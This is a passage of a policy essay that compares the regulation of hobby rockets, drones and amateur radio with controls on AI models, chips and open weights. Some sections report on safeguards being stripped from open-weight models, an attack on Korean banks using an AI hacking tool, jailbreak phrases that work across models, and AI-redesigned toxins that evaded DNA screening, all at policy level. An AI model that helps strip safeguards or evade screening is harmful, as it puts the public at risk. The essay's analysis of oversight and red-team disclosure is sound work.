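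Hobbyists replied that their rockets have no guidance, drift in the wind and carry very little. They also argued that a bomber has cheaper and easier materials available. One commenter checked a list on ATF's website of materials used in bombs and incendiary devices since 1991 and reported that APCP did not appear. ATF's response to that group of comments did not mention the list.

Both sides could have been right, because they were answering different questions. The legal test depended on APCP's normal use, which is flying rockets. ATF was concerned with what the rare malicious buyer could do with it, which is reasonable for a security agency but was not the test Congress had set. Walton pointed out that ATF could write a better rule or ask Congress to name APCP as an explosive. Neither has happened, and ATF's *Notice of the 2025 Annual List of Explosive Materials* still expressly excludes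 APCP.

### Sales to certified flyers

Dealers still checked buyers' certification after the permit requirement ended. The National Fire Protection Association's code for high-power rocketry allows dealers to sell large motors only to people certified by one of the rocketry associations, and many states have written the fire association's codes into law. Buyers show proof of certification, and their level determines the largest motor they can buy. Federal consumer-safety rules separately keep large motors away from children.

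This certification system predates the 2009 judgment, which removed one of the hobby's two checks without adding another. ATF's background check looked for a criminal record, while certification shows that a person has flown a rocket and recovered it intact. If dealers follow the code, certification also stops people outside the clubs from buying large motors. ATF understated this in 2006 when it dismissed certification because clubs impose it only on their members and it has "no application whatsoever to terrorists or criminals". But a felon willing to join a club openly can certify with one flight of a small high-power rocket and start buying motors, which the permit would have prevented.

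A determined person can also make propellant instead of buying it. Some experienced members of the Tripoli Rocketry Association do, and they have not needed a federal permit for it since 2009. They have to learn a good deal first, and the work is dangerous for anyone who hasn't, as it was for teenagers who tried it in the 1950s.

There has been no obvious rise in accidents or misuse since the permit ended, but the evidence is indirect because no agency appears to have published counts from before and after. ATF has left APCP off its list for seventeen years. It had warned strongly about the danger in 2006, and if criminals had since started buying rocket motors, it would have had a strong reason to use one of the routes that Walton left open. More people are also flying large rockets with less federal supervision. NAR told ATF in 2003 that it had more than 4,800 members, and it now gives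 its membership as over 8,000.

This suggests that the permit did little for everyday safety, which never depended on background checks. It doesn't show that the permit was useless, because the events that worried ATF are so rare that seventeen years with none would be likely even without the permit.

The effect on hobbyists is also uncertain. Tripoli predicted that it would lose 40% of its members if the permit were enforced, and NAR expected its local clubs to shrink by 10% to 80%. Both groups were opposing the rule when they made these forecasts. ATF answered that the law had applied to large motors since 1971 and that the rule only exempted the small ones.

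### The FAA's three classes of rocket

The FAA's rules apply at the launch site instead of the shop. They cover unmanned rockets that cannot climb higher than 150 kilometres and have a total impulse of at most 889,600 newton-seconds, and divide them into three classes.

| Class | What it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1: model rocket | Up to 125 grams of propellant and 1,500 grams in all, made of paper, wood or breakable plastic | Must not endanger people, property or aircraft |
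| 2: high-power rocket | Anything bigger, up to 40,960 newton-seconds | Clear of cloud, with an adult in charge, and at least 1,500 feet or a quarter of the expected altitude from bystanders, whichever is greater |
| 3: advanced high-power rocket | Anything bigger still | Those for Class 2, plus any that the FAA adds after studying the rocket |

A Class 2 or Class 3 flyer also needs the FAA's permission to launch at night, within five nautical miles of an airport, or in controlled airspace. Controlled airspace starts 1,200 feet or less above the ground over most of the country, so nearly every high-power launch needs permission. Clubs usually apply for a whole day or weekend at a time. Anyone flying a large motor must therefore use a club's field and permission or arrange their own.

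The upper limit of Class 2 matches the largest motor allowed under the associations' top certificate. Above that limit, the hobby has no standard certificate, and the FAA reviews each project separately.

The FAA's rocket classes keep law-abiding flyers' rockets away from aircraft, as LAANC does with drones. They will not stop someone who wants to launch from the back of a truck, because that person will not ask the FAA first.

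### The bar on new foreign drones

Drones have a chokepoint too, because almost every drone contains a radio, and most radios need FCC approval before anyone can sell them in the United States. On 22 December 2025 the FCC put all foreign-made drones and their critical components on its Covered List of equipment that the government considers a threat to national security. The FCC does not approve new equipment on the list. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, this restriction also covers American brands that manufacture abroad, and further restrictions apply to DJI and Autel, which Congress had named in the annual defence bill.

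The FCC (2025) stressed in its fact sheet that the decision would not disrupt "Ongoing Use of Previously Authorized Drones". People can keep flying the drones they own, and shops can keep selling models that the FCC approved before the cut-off date.

The FCC soon made exceptions. In January 2026 it exempted drones and components on the Pentagon's list of vetted products until 1 January 2027, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Covered List Updated to Include Certain Drones and Related Components* (2026). That exemption expires in less than a month unless the government extends it.

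The bar is a poor test of whether a chokepoint makes flying safer, because that was not its purpose. The government's interagency review cited risks to national security and to the safety of Americans from equipment made abroad. A drone made in the United States can do as much harm when it crashes, and its pilot can be just as careless.

The FCC's addition of foreign-made drones to its Covered List has probably had little practical effect so far, because older DJI models are still the most common drones in use. The effect will grow as those models age. Manufacturers often need new approval even for minor changes to a product (Inman, Roberson and colleagues, 2025, *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List*), so a company that can no longer get an old part may have to withdraw the whole model. The FCC has also created a procedure for restricting equipment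 it approved earlier. It could therefore go further, but it would then face opposition from the farmers, builders and police forces who use that equipment every day.

### Kits and home-built drones

Regulators can't rely on a manufacturer to apply the rules when someone builds a drone at home. The builder buys a frame, motors, a battery, a radio receiver and a flight controller, which is a small circuit board that keeps the aircraft level. The controller's software is free, and anyone can read and change it. Drone racers commonly build their own drones, partly because they crash so often.

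Home builders don't have to build in Remote ID if they add a module or stay inside a recognised flying site. Some free flight software includes a geofence, but the builder decides whether to switch it on. DJI's geofence could alert a pilot who had never thought about airports, whereas home builders encounter only the limits they have chosen.

The FCC's bar covers some of the parts, since its definition of critical components includes flight controllers, motors and batteries as well as radios. However, the FCC's power comes from its approval of equipment that emits radio signals, and a plain electric motor or carbon-fibre frame generally doesn't need approval. Builders can also keep using parts that were on sale before the bar. Commercial parts can support production on a large scale. During the war in Ukraine, workshops there have assembled enormous numbers of small drones, largely from such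 parts, many of them Chinese.

The skill needed to build a drone is the only real barrier left, and it stops careless people far more effectively than malicious ones. Someone who has soldered a drone together, set up its software and crashed it a few times has usually learned the rules along the way, but someone planning an attack can learn the same skills with patience. There is no published count of home-built drones, so no one can say whether their pilots break the rules more or less often than other pilots.

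### Why nobody can recall a model

An open-weight AI model is a file, so it has no parts to restrict, and every copy works as well as the original. If the developer deletes the model from its website, the copies people have already downloaded still work, and anyone who has one can post it elsewhere under another name. The developer cannot find out how many copies exist.

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models only to researchers who applied and were approved. Within about a week, someone had posted the files on a file-sharing network. Meta got some of the copies taken down but could not regain control of the models.

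Rocket motors also differ from model files in that each motor burns only once. A flyer has to go back to the dealer for the next one, and the dealer can check his certificate each time. Drones break or wear out. Because a model does not wear out, a person who has a copy never has to return to the supplier, and a check at the point of supply has only one chance to work. An old model falls behind newer ones, which matters to a business, but it can still do whatever made it dangerous.

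### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, both chaired by Republicans, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

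IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and to summarise some 250,000 customer-support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Both companies had downloaded the model files without paying a Chinese developer or signing a contract with one.

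That last detail makes the trend hard to measure, because there are no invoices or customer records to count. The committees' first finding was that such models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is difficult to track. They compared the situation with DJI's drones and with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. They thought AI would be worse. An engineer can find a radio on a tower and take it down, whereas a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

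The comparison is fair up to a point, but the committees were discussing two dangers that need different remedies. One is dependence on Chinese models. If much of American business runs on them, it takes on whatever biases or hidden faults they have, and switching is slow. Running the models on American servers, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the chance that customers' data will end up in China, but it doesn't remove the dependence. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise, which are ordinary reasons for the companies to choose them.

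The committees had more alarming evidence of the other danger, that anybody can use the same files to do harm. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, could build complete hacking tools without help, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Five months is within the four-to-seven-month gap that AISI had measured, so at least one open-weight developer has kept pace with part of this year's jump in hacking ability. The committees add that a user can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within a few days in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source hacking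 tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

The report's 12 recommendations deal mostly with dependence on Chinese models. They include barring those models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, creating an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and starting an American programme to build competitive open-weight models. A bill of materials would work for DoorDash, which has lawyers and auditors, but would not affect whoever broke into the Korean banks. Good American open-weight models might reduce the dependence, but they would also give the next attacker another model to choose from unless their developers held back the most dangerous abilities.

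### Chips and rented computing power

Hardware is the one input that remains scarce. Large models run on specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. The chips are expensive, and unlike a file, each one can be in only one place at a time.

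The United States has limited exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies got around the limits by renting chips in other countries and using them over the internet, without importing anything. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought in a rule that it said was meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

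Under the interim final rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. The rule also covers data centres that start serving such customers after buying their chips. Anyone already providing the service has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also extends the licence requirement to advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

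The rule defines "significant" as total processing performance above 12 million, which is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying the number of calculations it does per second by the length of the numbers it works with.

| Activity | Chips of similar power | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's training of its V3 model (2024) | 2,048 | About 270% |
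| Running the finished V3 model on one server | 8 | About 1% |

Under this rule, a Chinese company could not easily repeat DeepSeek's training run in a foreign data centre unless it took longer or spread the work across several sites. BIS anticipated the use of several sites, and counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. Running the finished model falls so far below the limit that the rule would never apply. The rule also does not apply to a criminal in Seoul or Chicago who rents a server in his own name, because it depends on where a company has its headquarters.

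The chokepoint therefore affects who can make the next powerful model but has little effect on the use of models already released. It also has not stopped smuggling. A House panel reported in April 2026 that China obtains restricted chips through "sophisticated smuggling networks" (Pearson, 2026, *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*). The government has been inconsistent too, relaxing the rules on direct sales ten months before it tightened those on remote access. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for licenses to sell H200-class chips to China with case-by-case review.

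The limits do appear to hamper Chinese developers. The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* quotes a report by an American commission on China, which found that Chinese companies were innovating close to the frontier "despite significant compute constraints". Both sides of the argument over chip controls can cite this finding, because Chinese developers are short of computing power but still produce models that American firms want to use.

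The November rule also deleted the export category that the Biden administration had created for AI model weights in January 2025. The category never covered published weights, because it would be pointless to require an export licence for something anyone can download. Its removal leaves American export controls aimed at the hardware.

Open-weight models can be controlled only before release, while the developer holds the only copies. Few companies can train a model near the frontier, and each one chooses whether to publish its weights. Some are already reconsidering for commercial reasons, and the committees note that new licences for Chinese models require certain large users to negotiate separate terms. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Such limits would slow the supply of new open-weight models more abruptly than any American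 rule has, though they would not affect copies already in use, such as the Qwen models Airbnb uses to answer guests.

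## Clubs, codes and self-policing

Rocketry and radio associations do a good deal of work that the government would otherwise have to pay for or leave undone. Hobby clubs write rules, inspect equipment and send people home. A dealer who asks for a certificate before selling a large rocket motor is relying on a club's judgement of the buyer. But clubs can't fine or arrest anyone, and outsiders can ignore them.

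### One in seven

Harry Stine, a rocket engineer, wrote a magazine article on building and launching rockets more safely, which led to the partnership behind the first factory-made rocket motors. According to the Museum of Flight's *Inspiring Rockets*, one of his readers was Orville Carlisle, a Nebraska shoe salesman and fireworks hobbyist who had developed a small ready-made motor in 1954. The two men and Barbara Stine founded the Model Missile Association in November 1957, and it became the National Association of Rocketry (NAR) a year later, according to the RocketReviews entry *National Association of Rocketry*.

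The people who sold factory-made motors founded the club whose code required everybody to use them. The rule was good for their business as well as safety.

Writers on the hobby often repeat the claim that home-made rockets killed or maimed one in seven of the people who tried them. The figure goes back at least to *Hobbies*, Time's report on NAR's eighth national meet in 1966. Time attributed it to NAR as an estimate for eight years earlier and gave no supporting data.

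The one-in-seven injury rate is almost certainly too high. Calculating it would have required a count of the people who tried and came to no harm, and newspapers report explosions rather than rockets that fizzle. The figure also fits badly with *Time*'s remark that mixtures of sulphur and zinc dust had blinded and burned "dozens". If home-made rockets of every kind had injured 200 people, a rate of one in seven would mean that only 1,400 people in the whole country were making them at the height of the craze that followed Sputnik. NASA's *Model Rocket Safety* still warns that mixing fuel kills and maims students every year, but it gives no number. Mixing fuel at home was surely much more dangerous than buying a motor, but nobody measured the difference.

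### The launch field

NAR writes its safety codes as personal promises. In the 1960s a member pledged, "My model rockets will not contain explosive warheads." The 2012 high-power code, reprinted in O'Reilly's *High-Power Rocket Safety Codes*, opens with a promise to fly only what the member's certification allows. The association can't change the wording freely. When a member asked for new rules on launch equipment, Lubliner (2024), who chaired the safety committee, replied that the codes depend partly on outside expertise and pointed to the national fire-protection codes.

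Flyers can break a promise to follow the rules when no one is watching, but most high-power flyers depend on a club for their field and for the FAA's permission. The club requests permission more than 45 days ahead, and it can cover a year. Landowners often insist on insurance. National Association of Rocketry members have $5 million of liability cover, and a club can get cover for the landowner too, according to the association's *Is Sport Rocketry A Safe Activity?*.

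Before flying a rocket at a launch, the flyer takes it to a check-in table. The National Association of Rocketry's *Safety in High Power Rocketry* (2017), a briefing for clubs, advises putting the most experienced people there, because they make bigger safety decisions at check-in than at the launch controls. The volunteers look up the motor on a list of tested motors and check the flyer's membership and certificate. They make sure the motor's thrust is at least three times the rocket's weight, examine the fins, and ask the flyer what should happen in flight and where. If they have doubts about the parachute, they take the rocket apart.

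A range safety officer can refuse any flight. NAR's instruction for the job is "Must just say NO", and the association warns officers about "launch fever", the reluctance to stop once everyone is ready. Members train for the role by doing it at a real launch under a mentor.

A flyer who is refused a launch loses an afternoon, but one who is expelled loses the field, the insurance and his certificate, which lapses with his membership. Without the certificate, he can't buy large motors from a dealer who follows the code. The club has its own reasons to be strict, since a grass fire usually leads the landowner to close the site to all its members. NAR's insurance policy also requires members to report accidents promptly, so the association hears about mishaps that a club might prefer to keep quiet.

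### The safety record

The National Association of Rocketry said in its public handout *Sport Rocketry* (2014) that there had been well over 500 million flights since 1957, with more than 12 million added each year, and that none had ever killed anyone. In November 2015, a model rocket killed a 50-year-old spectator at a Boy Scouts event in the California desert, hitting him in the face as he looked up after losing sight of it (CBS News, 2015). ROC, a local rocketry club that was holding its own launch about 25 miles away, explained in *November 14, First Anniversary of a Tragedy* (2016) that the rocket was mid-sized, below the high-power class. The club believes this is the only such death in the hobby's history, according to PBS SoCal's *Peace, Love and Rockets*.

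One death in 500 million flights is a remarkable record, but the flight total is only approximate. The National Association of Rocketry (NAR) still gives it as "over 500 million" on its safety page, although 12 years at 12 million flights a year should have added more than 140 million. Nearly all of the flights counted were by small, light rockets. There seems to be no separate count for high-power rockets, which are much more dangerous when they hit something. NAR's 2018 briefing *Safety in Sport Rocketry* compares the energies involved.

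| Moving object | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|
| Batted baseball | About 150 |
| Bullet from a .357 Magnum revolver | About 750 |
| 40-pound rocket descending normally under its parachute | 759 |
| Adult who has fallen from a second-storey window | About 3,500 |
| Rocket that went through the body of a parked car | About 7,700 |
| Level 3 rocket whose parachute failed, landing near the launch controls | More than 15,000 |

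NAR's safety committee reviewed more than 20,000 flight reports from 2006 to 2010, mostly for model rockets, and found an average failure rate of 8.5%. Three-quarters of the failures involved the parachute or another device meant to bring the rocket down gently. If that rate holds across 12 million flights a year, about a million fail in some way. The safety record therefore depends less on preventing failures than on keeping rockets light and people out of the way, and partly on luck. The 2018 briefing warns clubs that if large rockets keep drifting into the car park and missing all the cars, "We may be flirting with disaster."

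Power lines have killed more people in hobby rocketry than falling rockets. In its 2017 briefing, NAR counted five people electrocuted in the previous 15 years while trying to retrieve rockets from power lines. None of them died at a launch run by NAR or Tripoli, and neither did the spectator killed by a falling rocket in 2015.

That is weak evidence that clubs keep people safe. If club members make a million flights a year, which is a guess, they make one flight in twelve. Even if their flights were as dangerous as any others, we would expect only half a death out of six at club launches, so a count of none is unsurprising. The deaths do show how little a club can do about flights elsewhere. After the 2015 accident, NAR's president wrote that the association had almost no standing in the matter, in a statement that Paul Breed (2015) copied to a rocketry mailing list.

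### Volunteers who listen

Radio amateurs can hear one another break the rules from hundreds of miles away. For more than 85 years, ARRL had Official Observers listen for violations. The FCC then closed several regional offices, cut its field staff and asked for a more systematic program. ARRL (2018) announced that it would replace the observers with Volunteer Monitors, who started work in January 2020.

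There can be up to 250 monitors, with at most five in each ARRL section. They serve three-year terms and stay anonymous to the public. Applicants must belong to ARRL, have held a licence for at least three years and have no history of FCC enforcement against them. They go through training and at least one interview. The membership rule is open to criticism because the monitors police all American amateurs, most of whom don't belong to ARRL.

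A monitor who hears a violation sends in a report, often with a recording. The programme sends the operator an Advisory Notice, which ARRL's *January 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) describes as an attempt to settle the problem informally before the FCC intervenes. If that fails, a final notice may follow, and then a referral to the FCC. According to ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program*, referred cases get priority from the FCC and skip its online complaint process. The programme also writes to people who operate well. ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program Recognizes Good Operators* (2020) reports 17 such letters in the first quarter of 2020, including one to a 13-year-old.

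ARRL's monthly reports give a rough idea of the scale.

| Report | Latest month's listening (hours) | Notices and cases |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 4,300 | 25 open cases of rule-breaking, none yet sent to the FCC |
| January 2021 | 4,439 | 11 Advisory Notices |
| April 2021 | 3,909 | 21 operators warned over a single contest |
| November 2021 | 6,221 | 11 operators warned, one case sent to the FCC |

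The November figures work out to about one warning per 565 hours of listening. Monitors choose where to listen and are trained in what to ignore, so this rate doesn't measure how often amateurs break the rules. Most of the offences in ARRL's *November 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) were technical, such as a signal too wide for the band or a General licensee operating on frequencies reserved for the Extra class. The 21 contest operators in ARRL's *April 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report Released* (2021) had let their signals spill over the edge of a band.

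Informal contact seems to work well with such people. Riley Hollingsworth, a former FCC enforcement lawyer who ran the Volunteer Monitor Program, said in ARRL's *New Volunteer Monitor Program is Up and Running* that the operators he had reached by telephone or email had either stopped or explained themselves. Two monitors had written software that watches the frequencies of a popular digital mode and raises an alert when a call sign belongs to the wrong licence class. The software works only because operators broadcast their call signs and the FCC publishes who holds them.

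Despite the warnings, holders of the entry-level licence were still transmitting outside their permitted frequencies in October 2025, according to a member of an amateur radio mailing list (AK9R, 2025). The member suggested that people who teach and examine beginners remind them of the limits. Letters to past offenders will not solve the problem, because new licensees make the same mistake each year.

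Letters also get their force from the FCC. In 2021 one operator in Los Angeles learned that the programme had asked the FCC not to renew his licence until he resolved complaints against him. That threat doesn't work on someone without a licence. In March 2026 licensed amateurs complained about interference on a frequency in the same city, and FCC agents traced it to a house in the suburb of Bell. The FCC's records showed no amateur licence for the person there, so only the government could make him stop.

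### Drone pilots outside the clubs

Congress tried to give drone hobbyists the same kind of guidance. A recreational pilot must follow the safety guidelines of a community organisation that the FAA recognises. There are four of these:

- the Academy of Model Aeronautics
- the First Person View Freedom Coalition
- the Flite Test Community Association
- STEM+C Inc.

To be recognised by the FAA, an organisation must be a tax-exempt charity devoted to model aviation, support local clubs and help them develop flying sites. The organisations write their guidelines in coordination with the agency, as the FAA (2022) explained when it published the recognition procedure.

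Nobody has to join, though. A person who buys a camera drone online is legally bound to follow the guidelines of an organisation that doesn't know she exists. Members of a club can correct her and eventually expel her if she flies at their field, but she doesn't need a field. She can fly from a patch of pavement, whereas a high-power rocket needs a large, empty site. Recognised organisations can apply for identification areas, but these are useful mainly to people who build model aircraft and of little use to the owner of a new camera drone.

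The FAA also reaches hobbyists through volunteers called DronePros, a group it created in October 2018. They help people who have questions about drones or trouble with the agency's websites, according to the FAA's *Become a DronePro* (2018). Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Becoming Part of the DronePro Program and FAA Safety Team* describes how the FAA interviews and trains them and gives them equipment for local events. The public can find a DronePro in an online directory.

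The FAA had about 140 DronePros in May 2021, or roughly one for every 8,000 hobbyists registered in early 2020. They cannot punish anyone. They can help careless pilots who come to a talk or look them up, but those pilots have already started to take care.

### What self-policing needs

A reckless rocket flyer can lose his certificate or his place in the club, and the people watching will meet him again next month. A radio amateur can lose his licence, and everyone on the band can hear him, including people he will probably talk to tomorrow. A drone owner filming alone in a park has no certificate or club place to lose, and a stranger who sees her break a rule is unlikely to meet her again. Newcomers to all three hobbies may not know the rules, but only those in rocketry and amateur radio are likely to have someone correct them.

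The economist Elinor Ostrom reached a similar view in *Governing the Commons* (1990) by studying fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. Those that lasted usually had clear membership, monitors who were users themselves or answered to them, and penalties that started small and grew. ARRL's sequence of warning, final notice and referral fits this pattern closely. But the farmers she studied were protecting water they all needed. Rocketeers share a field and an insurance policy, and radio amateurs share a band of frequencies, while drone owners share little except public tolerance of drones.

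A code without penalties can be worse than no code. American chemical companies adopted safety and environmental commitments called Responsible Care after a leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the scheme with other chemical companies in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) and found that the members were cutting their pollution more slowly. The industry association had no real means of punishing members that fell behind at the time, so a heavily polluting company could join for the reputation without changing its practices.

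### Reporting software flaws

Computer security has a norm much like a safety code, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for flaws in software from Google and others since 2014, normally allows 90 days and then publishes whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. Google said in 2019 that makers had fixed more than 95% of the flaws within the deadline.

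A company that ignores a report faces embarrassment, and a researcher who publishes too early loses rewards, goodwill and possibly a job. Publication dates are public, so other researchers can see who broke the agreement. Researchers also deal with the same companies for years.

Companies can misuse rewards for reporting flaws to hide breaches. In 2016 hackers copied data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its reward programme, had them sign non-disclosure agreements and did not tell the public for a year. A jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstruction in 2022. Governments can also override the norm of reporting flaws privately to the people who can fix them. Since September 2021 China has required software makers to tell a ministry about flaws within two days. When an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a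 widely used program, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain it, the ministry suspended the business from a partnership for failing to tell it promptly.

AI is now straining the norm because reports take almost no effort to write. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the volunteers behind curl, a data-transfer tool inside billions of devices, used to pay for valid reports. He ended the payments in January 2026 because AI-written reports of imaginary flaws were swamping his team. By his account, the share of reports describing real flaws had fallen from over 15% to under 5%. Maintainers can't tell an honest researcher from someone pasting in a chatbot's output until they have spent an hour checking, and a person caught doing this can return under a new name.

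The disclosure norm fits flaws in AI models themselves less well. A phrase that gets past one model's refusals often works on other companies' models too, so the person who finds it may have to warn several companies, and training a model to resist it can take longer than patching a program. Researchers also risk losing their accounts for testing. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. Without such a promise, researchers who report flaws under their real names risk penalties that anonymous sellers of the same tricks avoid.

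### Model-sharing sites

Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models for anyone to download, has content rules and relies partly on users to report violations. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a researcher with a popular YouTube channel, uploaded a model he had trained on posts from a notoriously racist message board. Hugging Face blocked downloads within days, and more than 300 researchers signed a letter condemning his use of the model. The community reacted as quickly as anyone could reasonably ask, but more than a thousand people had already downloaded the model, and it could not get those copies back.

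Rules were less effective on Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models. Users uploaded small add-on files that teach a model to draw a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford University counted almost 35,000 of these files publicly available, most of them on Civitai. The files had been downloaded nearly 15 million times, and 96% depicted women. Many had descriptions that signalled sexual use, which the site's terms forbade without the subject's consent.

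In May 2025 Civitai banned all AI models of real people under pressure from its card payment processors, which had the same power over the site that a landowner has over a rocket club. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models re-uploaded to Hugging Face. An expelled uploader can switch websites more easily than an expelled rocketeer can find another field. Site owners and other users can see what people upload, but not what downloaders do with the files at home.

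Such sites still have some influence over careless misuse. An uploader with thousands of followers doesn't want to lose the account, and a licence or warning on the download page reaches everyone who downloads from it.

### Groups that vouch for their members

Some communities share dangerous knowledge only with people they have checked. Since 2008 Microsoft has told selected security companies about flaws in its software shortly before it releases fixes, so that they can prepare defences. A member that leaks this information gives attackers a head start. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech, after working attack code leaked from the programme. In the summer of 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, a Microsoft product, around the time the fixes came out, and Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked information again. It then stopped sending sample attack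 code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Expulsion worked as a penalty against one firm, but it has limits, because a member can endanger the others while obeying its own country's law.

Biologists have tried something similar for an AI problem. Companies that make custom DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. Researchers led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the screening software often missed them. They privately told the screening companies about the flaw, helped them write fixes and published in *Science* in October 2025. The updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. The researchers withheld the riskiest data, and a separate body, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, decides who may see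 it after checking each applicant's identity, employer and purpose.

An outside group of this kind could also spare security testers from applying separately to every AI company. It would have reason to expel people who abused its recommendation, because it would have a reputation to protect, much as a rocket club has a launch field to protect. To find out about abuse, it would need the AI companies to share what they saw in their logs.

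The DNA companies show how self-policing can fail when nobody checks compliance. Many belong to a consortium whose members promise to screen customers and orders. In an FBI-approved experiment, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Companies risked losing a sale if they questioned a customer, and had no reason to expect anyone to notice if they didn't.

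## Does the comparison with AI hold?

The case for applying the hobbies' rules to AI depends on four claims:

1. Most hobbyists complied with the rules.
2. Their compliance prevented serious harm.
3. People misuse AI in much the same way as they misuse drones, rockets and radios.
4. Governments and companies can control AI with the same tools.

If all four are true, similar rules should prevent serious harm from AI. If any of them is false, such rules might still work, but the hobbies would no longer be a reason to expect it.

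### Compliance and what it prevented

Hobbyists complied fairly well with rules that were easy to follow. By NAPA's shaky estimate, 7% to 14% of recreational drones were unregistered, and about 78% of the flights in the A50 study stayed under 400 feet. Compliance was also high where someone else did the work, as when drone makers built in Remote ID. It was poor where people had to spend money or give up something they valued. Only 18 of the 4,630 registered drones that seemed to need an add-on module had one on record, and CB users went without licences to keep their anonymity.

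Evidence that compliance prevented serious harm is much weaker. In *Grounding Innovation*, Ravich (2018) complained that the FAA never explained how registering hobby drones flown low over backyards would make anyone safer. The agency had published a list of 650 possible encounters with drones, but no data to separate real dangers from passing sightings. Ravich, a law professor, was not neutral, since he had been general counsel of a commercial drone company, but nobody has since produced that evidence.

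Defenders of the rules can rightly reply that serious accidents were always too rare for an effect to show, but that leaves both sides without proof. As far as the clubs know, falling hobby rockets have killed one person since 1957. Suppose the average without a safety code would have been two deaths over that period. By the usual formula for rare events, the chance of exactly one death would be 27%. If the code had cut the average to half a death, the chance would be 30%. One death is therefore almost equally likely whether the code removed three-quarters of the danger or none.

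The factory-made rocket motor is the measure most likely to have saved lives. It gave teenagers a safer way to do what they already wanted to do, instead of testing or registering them.

### A thousand ill-intentioned users in a million

Suppose a million people use a system, 1,000 of them mean harm, and 90% of all users comply with a registration scheme. How many of the 1,000 the scheme reaches depends on who the other 10% are.

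| | The 1,000 comply like everyone else | The 1,000 all stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the scheme | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Ill-intentioned users in the scheme | 900 | 0 |
| Ill-intentioned users outside it | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ill-intentioned share of those outside | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

An official who knows only that compliance is 90% can't tell which column describes the real world. If it is the right-hand one, raising compliance to 99% adds 90,000 honest people and none of the 1,000 ill-intentioned ones, who begin to comply only when the rate passes 99.9%. The truth is presumably between the columns, but nobody on the FAA's 2026 list of fined pilots had registered a drone when required, which suggests that it lies toward the right-hand one.

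The scheme is still of some use in the right-hand column, because not registering becomes a warning sign. An unregistered user is ten times as likely to be ill-intentioned as someone chosen at random, and at 99% compliance one unregistered user in ten is ill-intentioned. But this helps the police only if they can tell who is unregistered.

The total harm the scheme prevents also depends on how much of the harm is deliberate. We generously assume that joining halves a person's careless harm and stops their deliberate harm. Because about 90% of honest users join, careless harm then falls by about 45% in either case. The table adds in the deliberate harm.

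| Deliberate share of all harm | Total reduction if the 1,000 comply like everyone else | Total reduction if the 1,000 all stay out |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 43% |
| 50% | 68% | 23% |
| 95% | 88% | 2% |

Drone flying near airports probably belongs near the top row, and AI-assisted hacking near the bottom, since people rarely hack by accident. A scheme that is worthwhile for drones could therefore do almost nothing about hacking, even if the same share of people complied.

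### How AI misuse differs

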